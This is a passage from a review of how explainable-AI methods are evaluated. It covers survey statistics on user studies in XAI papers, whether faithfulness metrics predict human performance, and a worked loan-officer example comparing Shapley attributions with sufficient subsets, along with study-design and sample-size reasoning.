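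Baer and colleagues and Nofshin and colleagues both found that some people work out how to use an explanation and do well, while others stay near chance. This also makes group averages noisy. In a group of ten where five people get everything right and five guess between two answers, the average has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Prior beliefs add a bias that larger groups don't remove. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) shows that controlling for these beliefs can change the conclusions of a forward-simulation study.

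Some of the metrics must be poor predictors too. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, two faithfulness metrics had no correlation with any of the others. If two metrics are uncorrelated, at most one of them can have a correlation above 0.71 with human performance, because the squares of the two correlations can't add up to more than 1. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) proposes learning new metrics from human judgments instead. *AutoMetrics* (2025) did this for subjective tasks such as judging generated text, using about 80 human-rated examples, and its metrics had correlations with human ratings up to a third higher than those of earlier approaches. But the metrics sometimes picked up quirks of the dataset, so the test on new methods and models matters.

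The evidence for a real gap between automated scores and people's performance is strongest when the metric measures something other than what the task requires, as with the small and large raises. The evidence for a general gap is weak. Noise and a narrow range of scores could have hidden a moderate relationship between faithfulness and performance in the negative studies. But their results are equally consistent with no relationship on many tasks, so developers have no good reason to use a deletion score to predict how well people will do.

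An experiment could separate the four causes by using trained models whose important features are already known, such as the classifiers for computer-generated birds with removable parts. Researchers would make heat maps at many levels of correctness, compute the standard metrics for each, and have large groups of people predict the models' outputs. If people did better with more correct maps but the metrics did not correlate with correctness, the problem would lie in the metrics. If the correlation between metrics and people's performance grew as more people saw each map, that would suggest noise. If it disappeared when only the most correct maps were included, that would suggest a narrow range. If people did no better with more correct maps, even in large groups and after practice, the gap would be real for that task. Baer and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but they simulated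 the AI, so they had no trained network on which to run a deletion test.

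## How explanations are evaluated in practice

Few researchers have compared automated scores with people's performance, partly because most papers on explanation methods include no experiment with people. Survey estimates of the share that include one range from less than 1% to about 30%, depending on the papers covered and the method used to find experiments.

### Papers at machine-learning conferences

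Moshkovitz and colleagues found the 617 papers for their survey by searching abstracts from the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then using a language model to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models. The language model then answered 20 yes/no questions about each paper. These covered only what the paper claims, such as whether it claims to have run a user study with real people, and not how good the study was. The researchers asked the same questions about 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing.

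| Conference | Mainly proposes a new method | Formally defines the goal | Tests faithfulness | Includes a user study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 75% | 7% | 49% | 11% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 80% | 7% | 52% | 11% |
| ICML 2023 | 76% | 16% | 58% | 11% |
| ICML 2024 | 75% | 10% | 53% | 9% |
| ICLR 2024 | 75% | 14% | 63% | 11% |
| ICLR 2025 | 80% | 11% | 61% | 11% |
| Average of the six | 77% | 11% | 56% | 11% |
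| CVPR 2025 | 77% | 0% | 62% | 19% |
| ACL 2025 | 66% | 4% | 55% | 20% |

The share of papers with user studies hardly varies between the machine-learning conferences. About 20% of papers at these conferences emphasised theory, but only 11% formally defined explainability. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the theory typically dealt with side issues. About 76% of papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as finding faults in a model. Since only 11% had a user study, at least 65% claimed a benefit without one. A user study isn't always necessary, because researchers can show that a method makes a model more accurate without recruiting participants.

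The 11% figure for user studies is uncertain because the researchers agreed with 88% of the language model's answers that they checked. If the model were wrong 12% of the time on every question, it would label 12% of papers as having a user study even if none did. A user study is easy to recognise, so the error rate for that question is probably much lower, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm this.

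User studies look almost twice as common at CVPR and ACL, but those samples are small. The researchers identified 79 relevant papers at CVPR and 108 at ACL, but most of the published percentages match fractions with denominators of 26 and 56. The user study rates therefore probably reflect only five studies at CVPR and 11 at ACL.

### Why other surveys give different figures

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) read the papers themselves and found more user studies. They reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020. One third relied only on anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look convincing. 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Over the years, the share with only anecdotal evidence fell, while the share with user studies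 stayed around 20%.

The drop from 22% to 11% doesn't show that user studies have become rarer. Nauta and colleagues included CVPR, ACL and conferences on web search and data mining, and the 2025 figures for CVPR and ACL are also close to 20%. They counted only papers that introduced a method, whereas the 2026 survey also included papers that analysed existing methods. Research topics have changed too, with many recent papers studying sparse autoencoders or circuits, and these researchers may see other researchers as the main users of their explanations.

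Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure, 0.7%, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and searched the titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" followed by a word such as "evaluation", "experiment", "feedback" or "interview". They read the 253 papers that matched. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 had tested explanations with people.

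The 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254, which assumes that the 18,001 papers the researchers did not read had no human study. The published search terms do not include the word "study", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7%. But Nauta and colleagues' 22% is about 30 times as high as 0.7%. Major conferences may differ from the rest of the literature, but a search that misses "user study" could easily have missed most of the relevant papers.

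The share also depends on the type of explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) cites a survey of papers on counterfactuals. About 30% of those papers had some form of user evaluation, but only 7% compared different methods.

These surveys count very different things as a study with people. Some of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues included only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, yes or no. Others compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one that had grammatical errors or faulty logic. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. In Nauta and colleagues' sample, 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, and these studies made up about 5% of all the papers. Of 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated a method, they cite only 24 in which people predicted a model's output. A survey that counted only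 tests of performance on a task would therefore report a much lower figure than 22%.

Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in human-computer interaction run more experiments with people, but their survey left out that field's conferences. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) reviewed more than 100 papers with experiments on how people make decisions with AI. Researchers may also test a method that another group introduced earlier, as Hase and Bansal did with LIME and Anchors. The percentage of papers with a user study is therefore not the percentage of methods that have been tested with people.

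### What people who apply explanations do

Researchers who use explanations in their own field often don't evaluate them. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) examined 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem and called it explainable. Of these, 81% included no evaluation of the explanations, not even a case study. Ten of the 102 papers that used the SHAP software library evaluated its output, compared with 16 of the 49 that proposed a new explanation method. The sample included only open-access papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME.

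In *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saarela and Podgorelec (2024) reviewed 512 journal articles from many fields and found that most evaluated explanations using anecdotal evidence or expert opinion instead of quantitative metrics.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations, and asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct. Respondents could choose several answers.

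| How respondents checked explanations | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% | 13 |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | 4 |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct | 14.7% | 5 |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 8.8% | 3 |

When asked about difficulties, 15 of the 34 people (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. The 34 were not a random sample, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share who use metrics could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

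People who evaluate written explanations from language models may increasingly rely on automated scores. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, five of them research scientists at large technology companies. All nine said that automated judges and metrics were becoming popular. Those in industry said they almost always used automated judges for generated text, because they had to work quickly and could rarely collect human judgments. Three of the nine had never evaluated explanations directly and spoke from experience with similar tasks, such as judging translations.

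The interviewees did not find these scores easy to use. One said the most important problem was "making sense of the score", and another trusted a score if it matched their own judgment. A third said their team looked at a sample of the explanations because it had no time to read them all, and called this "not very satisfactory".

### Whether researchers check one kind of evaluation against another

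Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the three levels of evaluation as separate silos. Their percentages can't confirm this because they count each kind of evaluation separately. If 56% of papers tested faithfulness and 11% ran user studies, the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 11%.

By Nauta and colleagues' figures, at least 13% of papers must fall into both the quantitative evaluation and user study categories. The shares for the two add up to 80%, but at most 67% of papers can be in either, because the other 33% had only anecdotal evidence. Some of the papers in both categories may contain only one evaluation, since a user study that measures performance is also quantitative.

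A paper with both a deletion score and a user study may report them as two separate points in its method's favour, without comparing them. To show whether the levels are connected, a survey would have to record whether researchers compared the scores with people's performance. None of the 20 questions in the 2026 survey covered this. The closest one showed that about 4% of papers simulated a user study, but not whether anyone had compared the simulation with real users.

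*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* draws on 11 earlier surveys and concludes that researchers rarely validate a metric outside the setting in which they developed it. This supports the idea of silos more directly than the percentages do, and it fits the small number of validation studies. Everyday work includes exceptions, such as a professor interviewed by Hossain and colleagues who typically has people annotate a small part of a dataset and compares their annotations with the automated scores. This checks the metric against human judgment, but not against performance on a task.

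### Why many practitioners do without metrics

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has proved the metrics are relevant to their work. But 12 of the 34 respondents had used a metric, so "ignore" is too strong. The survey also had no question about why people had not used one, and none of the published answer options mentioned relevance. The paper contrasts practitioners with the academics who produce metrics, but 24 of the respondents were academics and only six worked in industry.

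The 15 people who did not know how to check an explanation may have had different reasons. Some may never have heard of the metrics, in which case they can't have rejected them as irrelevant. Others may have known several metrics but had no way to tell which one to trust, which would be closer to what Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest.

A lack of software is probably not the main obstacle. Dembinsky and colleagues mention a review that found 86 metrics in 17 toolkits, although many other published metrics have no code. Only four of the 34 respondents said they had found no easy off-the-shelf implementation, but they were asked about explanation methods, not metrics.

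Limited time and resources explain the shortage of user studies better than they explain the neglect of metrics. Ten respondents reported problems with computing resources or data, but these problems again concerned the explanation methods. Some metrics take a lot of computation, such as those that require retraining the model, but a deletion test only requires running the model more often. In Hossain and colleagues' interviews, time pressure led people to favour automated scores.

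Habit is a better supported explanation for why researchers skip evaluation. When asked why they had chosen their explanation method, 18 respondents said that it was easy to implement or well documented and 16 that it was popular, while 10 mentioned rigorous research. People who choose a method because it is easy or popular may well skip evaluating it if their colleagues do. Mainali and Weber likewise link the popularity of SHAP and LIME to their easy-to-use libraries. The low rate of evaluation among SHAP users is what one would expect if researchers assumed its output needed no further checking.

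Some users may also have a better way to check explanations than a metric. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that machine-learning engineers and research scientists were the most common users of explanations in the organisations it studied. An engineer who uses an explanation to find a fault can repair the fault and see whether the model improves. In the 2026 survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, although their impressions are weak evidence of a real benefit.

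The interviewees who doubted what a score means worked in settings where automated scores were common anyway. To test directly whether unproven relevance keeps practitioners from using metrics, researchers could give some teams a metric validated on their own task and other teams an unvalidated metric that is just as easy to run. If both groups knew which kind they had and used it equally often, unproven relevance would not be the obstacle.

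## Connecting the three levels in one evaluation

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose testing whether a property such as stability or small size helps people do a particular task, rather than assuming, as researchers often do, that it is an advantage for any explanation. For example, the hypothesis might be that shorter explanations help loan officers answer applicants' questions, and researchers would test it with people who do that task. If a metric for the property predicts how well those people perform, researchers could use it to compare further explanations without another experiment, as long as the task, users and models resemble those in the test. Moshkovitz and colleagues see this approach, task-grounded objective evaluation, as a cheaper complement to studies with people.

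### Seven steps, and when to go back

Moshkovitz and colleagues give the principle but no detailed procedure. An evaluator could apply it as follows.

| Step | What the evaluator does | When to go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and user | Names a task with right answers and the people who do it, and checks how well they do it unaided | If they already do well, choose another task |
| 2. Property | States which property of an explanation should help, and why | If no result could refute this, make the task more precise (step 1) |
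| 3. Proof | Proves that the explanation has the property, or finds out what it cannot tell anyone | If the explanation leaves the task's questions open, choose another property (step 2) |
| 4. Metric | Picks an automated score that should track performance on the task | If an uninformative explanation scores just as well, pick another metric |
| 5. Human study | Compares people who have the explanation with people who don't | If it doesn't help, change its presentation and repeat the study, or choose another property (step 2) |
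| 6. Validation | Checks the metric's predictions on explanations and models that played no part in choosing it | If the predictions fail, pick another metric (step 4) |
| 7. Re-checking | Repeats a small study from time to time | If the users or models have changed, repeat the human study (step 5); if the job has changed, start again |

Steps that don't require participants come before experiments with people. Chen and colleagues used a program that simulated a reader to prepare their experiment on finding a fault in training data. The program was right 63% of the time with the SHAP values for a single record, 84% of the time with ten records, and almost always with a hundred. So they showed participants 1,000 records per question, as scatter plots, and did not have to recruit people to learn that one record was too few.

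### The loan case

Suppose a loan officer has just approved the applicant with all three features. The applicant asks whether they would still be approved if their circumstances changed, for example if they left their job and moved house. They could lose any one feature, any two, or all three, which makes seven possible cases. The officer knows that the current score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, and must predict the model's decision in each case.

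One simulated reader has the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3 and 0.2) and subtracts the value of each lost feature from 0.9. Another has the two minimal sufficient subsets, {I} and {D}, and predicts approval whenever the applicant keeps at least one of these features.

| Features lost | Model's score and decision | Reader who subtracts Shapley values | Reader who knows both subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.9, approve | 0.6, approve | approve |
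| D | 0.9, approve | 0.6, approve | approve |
| R | 0.7, approve | 0.7, approve | approve |
| I and D | 0.3, decline | 0.3, decline | decline |
| I and R | 0.7, approve | 0.4, decline (wrong) | approve |
| D and R | 0.7, approve | 0.4, decline (wrong) | approve |
| I, D and R | 0.1, decline | 0.1, decline | decline |
| Right answers | | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

An officer who always predicted approval would also get five right, so the total alone doesn't show any benefit from the attributions. But the reader who subtracts recognises both refusals and three of the five approvals, an average of 80% over the two kinds of case, compared with 50% for always predicting approval. This reader's two mistakes are false warnings, which do less harm than wrongly telling an applicant that it is safe to quit.

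The evaluator could have found the problem with the attributions at the proof step. The second bank's model, a plain weighted sum, gives this applicant the same score and attributions, but in that model, losing steady income and long residence lowers the score to 0.4 and leads to a refusal. No way of reading the attributions gives the right answer at both banks, so the evaluator could have chosen another property without recruiting anyone.

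The two subsets settle more of the answers, six of the seven. Each subset guarantees approval by itself, which covers all five approvals. Since no other minimal subset exists, long residence alone must be insufficient, so the bank must refuse the applicant who has long residence but neither steady income nor low debt. The subsets don't settle what happens when an applicant loses all three features. A bank could refuse the applicant with only long residence, approve people with none of the features, and still have the same two subsets. The reader gets the seventh answer right only by assuming that losing long residence never helps an applicant.

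Going back to choose another property doesn't require giving up Shapley values. For the decision rather than the score, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A reader who predicts approval whenever at least 0.5 remains gets all seven answers right. A reader who thinks approval takes more than 0.5 gets only three right, so the bank would have to state the rule clearly.

The subsets also have a practical weakness, because the usual remove-and-verify algorithm returns only one minimal subset. A reader who is told only that steady income is sufficient, and takes it for the whole reason, expects a refusal whenever the applicant loses it, and so gets five of seven predictions right. Finding every minimal subset takes more computation, and there may be too many to list. For example, a model that approved anyone with at least 15 of 30 features would have about 155 million.

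A suitable metric for this task is the share of the seven questions that a simulated reader answers correctly. Additive completeness would not work, because the attributions satisfy it exactly. A metric based on size would score the single subset above the more useful list of two.

The result also depends on the model. At the second bank, any two features guarantee approval, but one alone does not. The reader who subtracts and the reader who knows all the minimal subsets both get seven of seven there. A bank that had validated attributions only on models like that one would not discover that they fail when features can replace each other.

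### Testing the simulated readers against loan officers

Real readers are less consistent than these simulated ones. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud as they predicted a model's outputs from either the weights of a linear formula or the rules of a decision tree. Some students given weights did rough sums, while others ignored the numbers and looked only at which features counted for or against an output. One student found it hard to decide when the total was close to the boundary. In the loan task, four of the seven totals after subtraction are within 0.1 of the threshold, so officers may do worse than the simulated reader in the table.

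In a larger experiment with 340 people, weights helped most on wine data, where the patterns were roughly linear, and rules helped most on mushroom data, which was less linear. The two banks differ in much the same way. Participants also found it harder to apply rules from memory than when they could see them.

Before planning a study, the bank should check that officers need an explanation. If they can enter the changed application and read the model's decision, they will get every answer right without one. A study makes sense for officers who answer questions away from the system, for example with a printed summary in a customer's home.

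The bank could randomly assign officers to receive no explanation, the attributions, one sufficient subset, or the full list of minimal subsets. The group that receives one subset is a useful control because its explanation has the same form as the full list but contains less information. The explanation should stay visible during the test if officers will have it in front of them at work.

An officer who saw only one model would soon memorise it. Chen and colleagues had the same concern about their program, so in some tasks they gave it a different model for each case. The bank could prepare 12 small lending models, six with interchangeable features and six that add up points, and give each officer six of them. For each model, the officer would predict the decision after all seven losses.

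*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure that would suit this study. A predictor sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input. They predict the new answer first without the explanation and then with it, so each officer would make 84 predictions. The group without explanations would also make each prediction twice, to measure how much people improve through practice alone. Nobody would learn the right answers until the end.

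Which cases the officers get wrong would matter more than how many. On the original loan model, officers who subtract should fail on the loss of I and R and the loss of D and R, while officers who always expect approval should fail on the two refusals, so both groups would score five of seven. If officers with attributions did well on the two double losses, the simulated reader would be a poor model of them, and the evaluator would revisit the metric. If officers with the full list did no better than those without an explanation, the evaluator would first try presenting the list more clearly.

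The number of officers matters more than the number of predictions, because some people work out how to use an explanation and others don't. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (SD / difference)²

people, where SD is the standard deviation of accuracy between officers. If that is 20 percentage points, detecting a difference of 10 points takes 63 officers per group, or about 250 in all. A difference of 20 points takes only 16 per group.

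Four groups, with only three kinds of explanation, would be too few to validate a metric by ranking methods, but 12 models and three kinds of explanation give 36 combinations, each seen by about 31 officers. The evaluator could adjust the simulated reader on six of the models, then check whether the simulated reader's accuracy predicts the officers' accuracy on the other six. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' program is a starting point for a better simulated reader. It has a limited memory and trades accuracy against time, and it matched participants' answers more closely than standard machine-learning models did.

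### What carries over from one level to another

A proof can save work at the other levels. If a verifier has certified that a subset is sufficient, there is no need to estimate its sufficiency from samples. If a proof shows that a question cannot be answered from attributions, there is no need to run an experiment on that question. But proving that an explanation has a property does not establish that it is useful, as the two wrong answers from the attributions show.

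Results with people can in turn show what is worth proving. Most researchers who study sufficient subsets try to find one small subset quickly. If officers did much better with the full list of minimal subsets, researchers would have a reason to use their computing time to find all of them for a small model.

Better performance by people does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), although random highlights contain no information about which words the model used. Without that control group, the whole improvement would have been attributed to LIME.

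Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue for a closer connection. In their scheme, a useful explanation must be intelligible and reasonably faithful, and a faithful one must be stable. They consider forward simulation a direct measure of faithfulness, since people could not predict the model's outputs from a false explanation. That is largely true of faithfulness to the model's outputs, but not of faithfulness to its internal computation. The random highlights are a counterexample to the claim that only faithful explanations are useful, at least if "useful" means helping people make better decisions. The loan model's correct attributions change sharply between two similar applicants, so a faithful explanation can be unstable.

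### A five-point checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues turn their recommendations into a checklist for research papers on explainability. The last column applies it to the loan study.

| Criterion | Good practice | Warning sign | In the loan study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A precise objective | A circular or undefined goal | Officers can predict the decision after any loss of features |
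| Falsifiable claims | An experiment could refute the claim | Claims that rest on axioms without evidence | Officers with the full list predict better than officers without it |
| Faithfulness | A test that fits the objective | A picture as the only validation | A verifier confirms that each subset is sufficient |
| Application | A concrete real-world use | Vague claims such as "helps trust" | Officers answer questions from approved applicants |
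| Evaluation in context | Tests with users in the intended setting | Only synthetic metrics | The experiment with loan officers |

Moshkovitz and colleagues point to earlier work that meets each criterion, such as research on counterfactuals for clear definitions, but acknowledge that there may be no single paper that meets them all. If a study in the real setting is impossible, they would accept a metric validated for the task. They also want reviewers to count a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution, even in a paper without a new method.

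The checklist is weaker than the proposal behind it because it does not require authors to compare their metrics with their user studies. A sixth item could require authors who report both to state how well the metric predicted people's performance.

### Where evaluation should begin

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem formally before designing a method. They complain that LIME's inventors never said which features would be correct to highlight, so "important" came to mean whatever the algorithm highlighted. Their process has six steps: find out what users need to know, turn this into a formal problem, design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only then improve qualities such as robustness. In the loan case, stating the task formally was enough to show that the attributions could not solve it.

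None of the six steps is an experiment on whether people do a task better. Haufe and colleagues consider human judgment important but insufficient, because an expert may reject a correct explanation of a pattern that nobody knew about. They also accept that nobody can prove that a formal problem matches what users meant, and recommend that mixed teams of specialists agree on whether it does. An experiment would be a better way to check the match. For example, it could show that applicants mostly ask how large a loan they can get. The bank would then have chosen the wrong problem, even if it solved that problem correctly and officers mastered the seven losses.

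Liao and colleagues start from the context in which people use an explanation. They asked 35 experts on explainability and 32 members of the public to rate 12 criteria on a five-point scale for purposes such as auditing a model or making a decision with its help. The experts' priorities changed with the purpose but not significantly with the field (lending, hiring or medicine). Across both groups, faithfulness averaged 4.66 for auditing. For judging what a system can do, it averaged 4.10, and being easy to understand rated higher. Compactness came second to last overall, although researchers who study sufficient subsets treat smaller ones as better.

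For decision support, the highest-rated criterion was that the explanation convey how certain the model is. Neither the attributions nor the subsets do this, and the seven-loss task would not reveal the omission. These ratings are best used to suggest which properties to test, because they are opinions from small samples, and people in other experiments have preferred explanations that made them rely too much on bad advice.

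Haufe and colleagues also begin with users' needs, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They differ over what should count as success. Haufe and colleagues want a formal criterion of correctness for each use, whereas Liao and colleagues accept simplified tests and proxies, as long as researchers choose them for the context.

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) compares an explanation system to software, which engineers test part by part, then in larger units and finally with customers. Sokol and Vogt would check the algorithm's output for technical correctness and separately test whether its presentation works for people, which makes failures easier to locate. They consider it dangerous for an explanation to be effective but incorrect, and a waste of effort to produce a correct one that is ineffective.

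Sokol and Vogt go further and argue that a new algorithm for an established type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, needs no new user study. This is riskier, as the loan case shows. The Shapley values are correct and people can subtract, so each part would pass its own test. The failure appears only when a reader combines the two to answer this question. Sokol and Vogt themselves warn that results with users often do not transfer to other settings.

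Guo and colleagues would value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They first calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with all the available information than with none. For the seven losses, always predicting approval gives 5/7 and perfect use of the information gives 7/7, so the maximum gain is 2/7. They then measure how much of this gain people already achieve unaided. If officers average six of seven, only 1/7 is left. Finally, they measure the actual improvement in an experiment.

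A program computes an explanation from inputs and predictions that the ideal decision-maker already uses perfectly, so the explanation adds nothing for this person. It can help real people only because they miss some of the information in those inputs. Guo and colleagues applied this reasoning to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews, and found that the explanations contained little useful information beyond what people's own judgments already captured. They conclude that their calculation would have predicted the disappointing result. But they did the calculation after the results were known, so a correct forecast for a new experiment would be stronger evidence.

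Explanations cannot be judged by decision value alone. By that measure, the random highlights on hotel reviews were nearly as good as the real ones. A US lender must give accurate reasons for a refusal, even if inaccurate ones would help applicants more. For such uses, an explanation has to pass both a faithfulness test and a test with people.

Others would rather keep developing methods, and Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss three arguments for doing so. Many current methods are so flawed that it may be better to discard them than to build a theory around them. New methods can give practitioners useful results soon, while foundations may take years. In deep learning, successful methods came long before any theory.

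Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations that would also apply to future methods, not theorems about current ones. They also think the comparison with deep learning fails because deep learning researchers could see predictions improve on shared benchmarks, while explainability has no such signal of progress. Their reply is convincing for methods supported only by a few attractive examples. It is less convincing where a measurable task exists, as in the benchmarks for detecting concepts and steering language models. Researchers can improve methods for those tasks by trial and error, much as they did in deep learning, and Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask them to stop.

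### The cost of validation

A study with 250 loan officers covers one task at one kind of bank, and few organisations could afford one for every use of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested pooling results in a table with tasks as rows and methods as columns. Researchers would fill in some cells and use the patterns to predict the rest. Tasks might resemble each other in how much time people have, how expert they are, or whether they need to understand one decision or the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that each cell would be expensive to fill. Ten tasks and 20 methods make 200 cells, and at 63 people per cell, filling a quarter of them would take more than 3,000 participants.

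Sokol and Vogt hope to reduce the work with a shared library of tested components, and Chen and colleagues hope to do so with simulations that eliminate weak candidates early. Both approaches could reduce the number of experiments, but researchers would still have to run enough experiments to find out which results transfer.

Validating a metric is worthwhile only if people will use it many times. A bank that has to choose once between two explanations should test those two directly. A company that expects to compare 50 versions of an explanation for the same users could quickly make up for the effort of validation. Where a wrong explanation does little harm, a few simple checks may be enough.

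### When understanding is the goal

Some researchers want to know how a model works but aren't trying to improve a decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this goal legitimate and mainly criticize methods whose inventors promise practical benefits. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted that scientific understanding is hard to turn into a task because nobody can state in advance everything that would count as knowledge.

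Part of such an evaluation can be set up as a task. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. They then gave a third language model, Qwen3-14B, the most important sparse-autoencoder features for a text and had it classify whether the model under study had been trained on toxic comments. Its accuracy did not improve with one feature and rose by 4 percentage points with five. The researchers calculated that three features contained almost all the useful information, so the simulated reader failed to use much of what it was given. The experiment included no people and covered one narrow question about a model.

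A researcher can also test an explanation of a model's internals by predicting the result of an intervention, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped a component inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A correct prediction supports the explanation, even if no one finds a practical use for it.
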